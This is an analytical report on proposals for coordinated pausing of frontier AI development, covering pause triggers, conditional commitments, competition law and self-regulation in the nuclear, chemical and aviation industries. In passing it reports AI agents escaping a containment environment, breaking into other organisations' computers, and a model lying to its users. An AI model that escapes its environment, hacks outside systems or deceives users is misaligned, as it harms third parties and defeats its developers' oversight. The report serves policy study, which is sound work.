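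They prefer a single auditor that evaluates every participating developer's models. Their candidate in 2023 was ARC Evals, now called METR. In August 2026, such an auditor could have run one hacking test on Astra and on its competitors' best models, and told each company whether to stop. The companies would not have had to exchange results or trust one another's tests, but they would have had to let one small organisation halt work worth billions of dollars, based on tests that don't predict a model's behaviour very well. The auditor would also need enough staff to decide quickly, because every week of delay would cost its clients money.

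A company could abuse any of these versions. The leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay competitors about to overtake it, and a laggard might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since faking an alarm would need the cooperation of several teams. They also warn that developers could keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ended. So a pause that stops only large training runs may just postpone the danger.

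Alaga and Schuett thought that the risk of China catching up was exaggerated, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That reason is much weaker now, since several Chinese companies compete at or near the frontier. Their other reasons, that pauses would be short and that American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, remain more plausible. *Response to Coordinated pausing*, a comment on their paper, objects that developers who fear falling behind would need a clearer account of what they gain by joining a pause.

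The scheme would also have missed the incident of 20 September, because the model got out of an environment that OpenAI believed was closed rather than failing a test of dangerous abilities. If developers adopted coordinated pausing now, they should add failed containment to the triggers. Other developers could then check their own systems for the same gap, which would take days instead of months and be much easier to agree to.

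Alaga and Schuett wanted the Frontier Model Forum to make a commitment to pausing a condition of membership. The review processes that the Forum now requires cover only the release of a member's own models, not their training.

### Calls for a slower pace

Calls for restraint have a poor record. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

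In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a more cautious letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories urge the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but do not ask anyone to stop. They believe that AI may soon do most AI research, and that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone.

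The letter's signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Their comments show less agreement than their signatures suggest. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like developers to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that senior people want to be able to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they would do it.

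Amodei went further in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier", a 3,800-word essay that asks the industry to make its models more capable at a slower rate. Fladgate lists his reasons: the Hugging Face incident, the harm that swarms of misaligned agents could do, and signs that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves. He proposed three measures:

- outside evaluators with permanent access to developers would verify their safety measures;
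- the leading developers would coordinate on common safety standards, with a narrow exemption from competition law;
- democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other.

Anthropic could begin the first of Amodei's three measures alone, and did. The other two depend on rivals and governments. The essay is incomplete as a shutdown commitment because there is no agreed unit for measuring a slowdown and the three measures include no trigger. Altman, Musk and Hassabis could therefore endorse it without changing anything immediately. Anthropic's own conduct that month was also mixed. It decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI institute for testing before release, the first time it had skipped this step for a major model.

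Zuckerberg thinks developers have enough reason to be careful without coordination, and pointed to Meta's delay of one of its models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later partly supports him, since no agreement required it. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because a model that lies to its users is a bad product. Customers don't exert that kind of pressure on what happens during training, and an escaped agent may harm people who aren't customers. OpenAI did pause its training at its own expense, but only after its agents had broken into other people's computers. Incentives that work only after an accident are of limited use if the first accident could be very large.

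Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new regulation and dismissed warnings of extinction as unscientific, but he said that developers who cannot contain their experiments should shut down rather than ship unsafe products. Since even a sceptic accepts failure to contain experiments as a reason to stop, a first joint commitment may be easier to build around containment than around a general slowdown.

In a newer OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, offer a starting point for shared safety standards and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A capability limit could serve as a trigger more easily than a slower pace could, if developers agreed on how to measure capability.

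### Mutual support or mutual excuse?

Anthropic made a conditional commitment in a June 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Felstead reports that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers did the same "in a verifiable manner". It wants several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and acknowledges that they would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

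If every leading developer made this promise, they could all keep it without ever stopping, because each would be waiting for the others. They would need a date or event at which they all stop at once. The event could be a system reaching a fixed threshold on a shared test.

Developers would also have to decide how many rivals must comply for the promise to bind them. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of passing inspection. If all five must comply, the pause holds 59% of the time. If at least four must comply, it holds 92% of the time. Under the looser condition, one free rider or one faulty inspection would not release everyone from the promise. This is safe only if the fifth rival is too far behind to take the lead during the pause, so the four that comply would have to include the developers closest to the frontier.

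The clauses in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards because a rival is careless, rather than asking it to stop because a rival has stopped. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI and Google at 8, and a competitor releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI's framework would let it drop to 4, which is still stricter than that competitor. Google would then have grounds to follow, because two major developers would be far below its own level. The least careful company would have led both of the others to weaken their safeguards without breaking their own rules. OpenAI must announce such an adjustment, which at least gives critics a chance to object before Google reacts.

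Such clauses have some justification. If a developer knows that its rivals will relax their safeguards once it relaxes its own, it has a reason not to go first. A company is also more likely to sign a promise that doesn't bind it while everyone else races. But the developer that invokes the clause also judges whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable, usually without having seen them. A voluntary body could make that judgement instead. Members would have to keep their safeguards at the promised level until the body, or an evaluator acting for it, confirmed that a rival had fallen below that level.

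Conditional promises also require developers to share news faster than they do now. If Anthropic had promised in September to pause for as long as OpenAI did, it would have stayed paused until 23 October, when it would have learned that OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October. Having lost three weeks, it would have been unlikely to make the same promise again. The body could prevent this by requiring members to announce a restart several days in advance and having an embedded evaluator confirm that nothing had started early.

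## Does competition law allow rivals to coordinate on safety?

A rule requiring members to announce a restart in advance would help them trust each other's pauses. But it would also be an agreement among competitors about when each works on its next product, and such an agreement can be illegal even if its purpose is safety.

Suppose two developers have models ready for March but agree to wait until June so that both can test more. Customers get the new models three months late, just as they would if the developers had agreed to delay to save money, and neither developer has to worry about losing customers to the other in the meantime. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete in this way, and it has no general exception for good motives.

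### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not break it. But a court can infer an agreement from what companies told each other and what they did next, even if they signed nothing.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge agreements in two ways. They condemn some outright ("per se"), such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Whoever sues must first show the harm. The companies can answer that buyers also benefit, for example from a better product, and whoever sued can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved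 the same benefit.

Safety has only a limited place in this weighing. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to shoddy work and endangered the public. The Court rejected this defence because the argument assumed that competition itself was harmful, and only Congress can make an exception on that ground. Developers can still argue that joint testing gives customers more reliable models, which is a benefit within the market. But the main argument for a joint pause is that competition is dangerous, and developers can't expect to win with that argument.

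A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, defends this restriction. The contributor argues that enforcement agencies have no expertise in weighing competition against safety, and that if they accepted safety as an excuse, companies would offer many other social goals. The rule is reasonable for engineers' fees but harder to accept if the danger is a catastrophe. A court might look for a way around it in that case, but no company's lawyers would rely on a court doing so.

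Joint work among rivals can also hold safety back, because agreeing on a common pace can slow safeguards as well as dangerous products. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled the same year.

### What European law forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose purpose or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". Unlike the Sherman Act, the article states when a restrictive agreement is lawful. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and they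 can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, tested fourteen forms of cooperation among AI developers against European competition law, including some that would make sense only when AI is more advanced. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101. A few months later, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies had agreed with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A voluntary body should therefore write its safety standards as minimums that any member may exceed.

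The Commission may be more sympathetic to AI developers. Fladgate reports that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September 2026 that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support efforts to "pace the frontier". The invitation doesn't suspend Article 101, but the Commission would find it awkward to punish companies for talks it had hosted.

### From shared tests to an agreed pause

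The table ranks six kinds of cooperation by their approximate risk under American law. No court has ruled on any of them in an AI case, so the ranking is a judgement based on the general rules.

| Cooperation | Risk | What lowers it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | low | publishing them for everyone | requiring tests that only the largest companies can afford |
| Exchanged vulnerabilities | low | sending only technical details | adding product plans or launch dates |
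| Cross-testing | low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | keeping results away from product teams | letting testers see a rival's plans |
| Common release conditions | moderate to high | an open process, with each company free to decide on its own launch | a binding rule or an agreed date |
| Excluding a non-compliant firm | moderate to high | published criteria, an appeal, and loss of membership only | refusing to sell it something it needs to compete |
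| An agreed pause | high | a narrow trigger and a short, fixed limit | an open-ended slowdown of all frontier work |

Developers run less risk under competition law when they tell rivals about faults than when they share their plans. A developer can tell its rivals about a new jailbreak. But if it adds that its next model is much better at programming and will launch on 3 March, they learn how hard they need to compete and until when. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis, draws a similar line between technical threats and matters such as capabilities, training investment and release timing. Testing a rival's unreleased model is close to that line because the tester learns about the product as well as its faults. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025.

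Common release conditions bring a different problem. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a post on the blog aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether its competitor's model will pass. Something similar happened with electrical safety in the United States in the 1980s, when makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings, packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a plastic rival. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to them, even though the vote was formally about fire safety. A body that sets release conditions for AI would be in a stronger position if independent experts chose the threshold and the reasons for it were public.

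In a 1985 case about a purchasing cooperative for stationery shops, the Supreme Court held that expelling a member is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something that rivals need in order to compete. Losing access to the Frontier Model Forum's reports of jailbreaks probably wouldn't put a developer out of business. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all members, also rent out the computers on which other companies train their models. Jointly refusing to serve a developer that skipped its tests would be the most effective penalty, but it would be a boycott and therefore the hardest to defend.

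Felstead says an agreed pause carries the highest antitrust risk because it can readily look like a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Sherman Act. He nevertheless thinks coordinated pausing could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. He also examines OpenAI's old charter, which promised to "stop competing" with a rival and "start assisting" it. The promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but assisting the rival would presumably need its consent, which could turn the whole clause into an agreement.

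The wording of a pause commitment can also lower its legal risk. If each developer stops only when its own model fails a shared test, customers can still use the models that pass. That is much easier to defend than a contract to stop together, although a court could still infer an agreement if rivals drafted their policies together.

### The dispute of 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Three days after the essay, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to discuss it.

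On the same day, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he argued that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let incumbents work together. Two enforcers from the previous administration also rejected an exemption, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

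The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Kanter's answer works for sharing information about vulnerabilities, and Amodei may not need a waiver for most safety conversations. But Kanter's answer doesn't help with a joint slowdown, which was the purpose of Amodei's essay. A waiver limited to conversations might not cover a slowdown either.

The Justice Department was more encouraging. In April, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" while his staff watched AI companies for unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). On 17 September, Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of antitrust, said the administration was considering whether to extend its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to threats from AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked for a meeting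 (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his cartel accusation the day after the essay, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. One of his examples is credit rating. In 1975, he writes, the American securities regulator recognised three rating firms without publishing how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. These firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison is a good argument against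 a closed list of evaluators whom developers pay, but it is less relevant to whether developers should slow down.

An agreement among leading rivals to develop more slowly resembles a cartel in form, since it limits what each of them offers, but it differs in who gains. An ordinary cartel tries to keep outsiders from taking its customers, whereas a real slowdown by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give Cohere more time to catch up. Gomez, Cohere's CEO, has more to fear from a body that lets the leaders keep their pace and write rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he wants the public and governments to find solutions to AI's risks, in consultation with industry.

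### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also uses the July letter from developers' employees as evidence. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

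The subscribers have to show that the endorsements amounted to an agreement, although nobody set a speed or a date and OpenAI released no schedule for slowing down. They also have to show that they were harmed as a result. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar problem in a case about Google's search deals, where a judge dismissed consumers' claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would have existed without the deals.

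Even a weak antitrust case can frighten companies, because a private plaintiff who wins in the United States collects three times the loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that the companies' agreement to slow down for six months made the subscriptions worth 5% less during those months. The loss is $300 million, so the companies would owe $900 million.

### Ways to reduce the risk

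A developer can describe a proposed collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the collaboration. Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026), in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*, note that the department has resumed issuing these letters. A letter would suit a defined project, such as cross-testing unreleased models under named safeguards. It wouldn't stop subscribers or a state from suing, though a court might find the department's reasoning persuasive.

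General guidance would help more companies, but it would have the same limit. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of exemptions doesn't mean that he opposes guidance. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when aicentral wrote in July. One research group suggested a safe zone for joint research by companies with up to 25% of the market. That would be of little use to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, since their combined share is probably far higher. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a better model for them because it depends on what companies share, not how large they are. It covers technical threat information but not prices, output or strategic plans.

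The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standards bodies. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose in court. In the subscription example, that would cut the bill from $900 million to $300 million. Since 2004 the act has also protected standards bodies that have open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal, but not the companies taking part in them.

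The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead proposes that Congress allow such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and review. He also suggests an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, like the one Congress created for cyber threats in 2015. Of these remedies, only a statute could block private lawsuits as well as government ones. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed a special exemption, partly because they expected Congress to write it badly, but many wanted guidance.

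A neutral intermediary can remove company names, launch dates and capability scores before passing on a safety finding. This reduces the legal risk of sharing the information, but an unlawful agreement is still unlawful. In July 2026, an American appeals court revived a lawsuit over casino hotels in Atlantic City that had used the same pricing software. The plaintiffs allege that each hotel knew its competitors were also giving the software private data, and that the hotels mostly followed its recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas. An auditor that tells each developer about its own model's faults is therefore fairly safe legally, but much less so if all the developers have promised to pause when it orders them to.

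### A barrier or an excuse?

Competition law is a real obstacle to a binding joint pause, an agreed launch date or a boycott of a careless developer. It also discourages some lawful cooperation, because a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of being sued as well as the chance of losing. For this reason, the members of the Frontier Model Forum limited what they told each other about distillation.

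But many of the failures in 2025 and 2026 had nothing to do with antitrust law. A developer doesn't need its rivals' consent to publish a safety report on time, notify a government of a break-in, give evaluators access to staff or pause its own training. Antitrust law also didn't stop the Forum's members from signing an agreement on vulnerabilities in March 2025, three months after the government had withdrawn its guidelines. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

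A company's requests to regulators can help show whether antitrust law is a real barrier to coordination or an excuse. A developer that blames the law could send the Justice Department a specific plan that states what would trigger it, how long it would last and what information the developer would exchange. If the department objected, the developer would have good evidence that the law was a barrier, and Congress would know which restriction to reconsider.

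## Has voluntary self-policing worked in other industries?

Nuclear operators, chemical companies and airlines have run joint safety schemes for decades, and biologists once agreed to stop a class of experiments. Each effort relied mainly on one mechanism that a voluntary AI body could use: inspection in nuclear power, reputation in chemicals, shared information in aviation and a joint stop in biology. The results range from very good to probably harmful.

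### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. Something very similar had happened at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had warned the crew at Three Mile Island. Later that year, the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* lists the weaknesses INPO was meant to correct, including poor training and the failure to share operating experience.

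INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. A team of its own staff and experienced operators on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks on site, watching crews at work, interviewing staff and reading maintenance records. It then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The utility gets the report and the rating, but the public doesn't. This confidentiality gives managers less reason to hide faults from inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near the plant from learning what the inspectors saw.

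The main penalty for a bad rating is embarrassment in front of other chief executives. They meet several times a year, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they must attend the meeting about INPO's evaluations. There they see one another's ratings, with names attached. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. Public scorecards for AI companies rarely have this effect, because most readers can't judge the grades and the executives don't have to face those readers.

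The other executives also have money at stake. Under American law, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power commentator, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry set up INPO so quickly. He probably exaggerates, because in 1979 the law capped an owner's contribution at $5 million per reactor per accident, and utilities had more to fear from a government that might close their plants. But insurance does help keep members in INPO. Devanney says a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get coverage, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

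Peer pressure did not work quickly at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. An INPO study in December 1985 found that the company's performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Its *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* also quotes warnings INPO sent to the company's chairman. In June 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, penalised the company for repeated operator errors, but neither INPO's warnings nor the penalty was enough to fix the problems.

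On 24 March 1987, the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. After initial checks, it ordered the company a week later to shut down the one reactor still running, and gave it 36 hours to do so. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) recounts these events but doesn't name the source of the information. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study mainly of the chemical industry, reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. That case may be Peach Bottom, but it isn't certain that INPO prompted the order.

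INPO's influence is easier to see after the shutdown. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a letter about "serious performance problems" and called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later (Three Mile Island Alert). The NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators up to $1,000 each (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*). Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*).

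INPO had noticed the decline 15 months before the shutdown, but the company could tolerate private criticism. INPO's opinion of its management carried much more weight after the shutdown, because the company could not tolerate having two reactors idle.

American reactors have become far more reliable since 1979, but it's hard to say how much of that is due to INPO. Every utility with a reactor joined, so there are no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Owners also had a commercial motive, since they sell more electricity when their reactors rarely break down. INPO's Jeff Place gives utility teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and lists INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

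Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed book about INPO in 1994, was more positive and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that INPO had advantages. It had few members, regulation limited the economic competition between them, and the NRC was, in Rees's words, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It seems safest to credit both INPO and the NRC. Operators trusted INPO, which found problems that the NRC would have found later or not at all, and the NRC gave operators a strong reason not to ignore them.

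INPO lacks the independence that researchers have demanded of AI evaluators. Its members fund it, and the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities. INPO still criticized Peach Bottom harshly, probably because those executives expected an accident at another company to hurt them too.

### Chemicals

In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also hurt other chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

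Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in the result with its chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

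Only some chemical companies belonged to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires factories to file. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how much dirtier or cleaner it was than predicted.

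Members were more likely to be large, well-known companies and to pollute more than others in their line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but given these results they don't insist that it did harm.

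Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, so a member could truthfully point to a large improvement since joining. Without the comparison to non-members, Responsible Care would have looked like a success. A voluntary AI body could look successful for the same reason, so if it reports that its members' models have become harder to jailbreak, it will also need to show how non-members' models changed.

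Companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, members might look bad even though the programme was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, and its Louisiana plant would then become a member for a reason that doesn't directly affect pollution there. The method fails if Dow takes cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, so the researchers used statistical tests to check for this.

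The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to almost four years of reductions. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, which used a smaller sample and a different measure, found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some of its calculations. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution overall.

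King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme can make pollution worse by acting like insurance for its members. A company in a respected scheme looks responsible, so campaigners and officials watch it less closely, and it can spend less on cleaning up. A developer that signs a declaration on AI safety could benefit in the same way.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, estimated that it prevented only 0.66. The benefit could therefore be less than a quarter of the first estimate, though even that would save $180 million a year.

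The most likely explanation is that companies followed the codes where they had their own reasons to. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady pollution harms other people and few of them notice. AI developers might similarly be quick to adopt one another's methods for containing agents, since an escape would embarrass the company, but slow to keep promises about tests that outsiders can't see.

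King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would improve the programme. The association announced such a system in 2002 and made certification by independent auditors compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' and non-members' plants over the same years. It found no statistically discernible effect across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), which used data from 1,136 plants, also found no statistically discernible effect on the number or severity of accidents.

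Certification may still have had some effect, since a small one could be lost in noisy data and some members may have improved before the auditors arrived. But these results give reason to doubt that embedded evaluators would solve the problem by themselves. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and the environment, but they did not limit its emissions. An AI evaluator that confirms a developer has a safety framework and follows its procedures could similarly issue a clean report on a dangerous model.

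King seems to have been more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he mentions a government report that credits his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The later studies give little support to that claim. There is better support for his general conclusion that successful programmes have both an impartial check on compliance and some outside pressure, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. Responsible Care added an impartial check in 2005, but its members faced little outside pressure.

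### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles airport flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they were allowed to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to collect the reports instead. Pilots, controllers and mechanics tell NASA what went wrong. Its analysts may call back with questions before they remove anything that identifies the person and circulate the lesson. In return, the FAA doesn't fine or suspend people for an unintentional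 violation if they reported it within ten days. The protection excludes crimes and accidents, and the FAA can still investigate using evidence from other sources.

The scheme has collected well over a million reports. They can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report, but a single report can reveal a danger. NASA also takes reports from individuals, so an airline's managers can't decide for everyone to keep quiet. Under the information-sharing agreement among AI developers, the company decides whether to report. An engineer who saw an agent escape has no neutral agency like NASA to tell, and no promise that an employer or regulator will overlook an honest mistake.

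The FAA later started its own non-punitive programmes. Its *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that mistakenly landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower in 2017 and reported it. Because the crew talked freely, investigators learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, leaving only the taxiway lights visible. If the crew had kept quiet for fear of punishment, another crew could have made the same mistake.

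Reports are only useful if someone analyses them and acts on them. In 1997, the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members include Boeing, Airbus, airline associations and the unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Its first target was to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years. *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA, describes how analysis teams each studied one type of accident, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and separate implementation teams worked out how to introduce the remedies. The members decide by consensus, and airlines adopt the measures voluntarily.

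They also check whether a remedy works. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that pilots thought some of the warnings were wrong and were starting to ignore the system. Analysts combined data from many airlines to find out what set off the false alarms, and the team then introduced two changes that reduced them. A single airline would have had less data and taken much longer to find the pattern.

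The risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, slightly more than the target. The FAA partly credits new aircraft and regulations, but nobody can say how much they contributed. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one can change the figures a lot. A crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. Still, the team had set a numerical target in advance, so anyone could check whether the industry met it, and no AI body has done the same.

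The airlines' cooperation is only partly voluntary. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that the team identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't. The FAA also punishes reckless or deliberate violations and can take away an airline's right to operate. Honest mistakes are therefore safe to report, but an airline that refuses to fix the cause risks action by the FAA.

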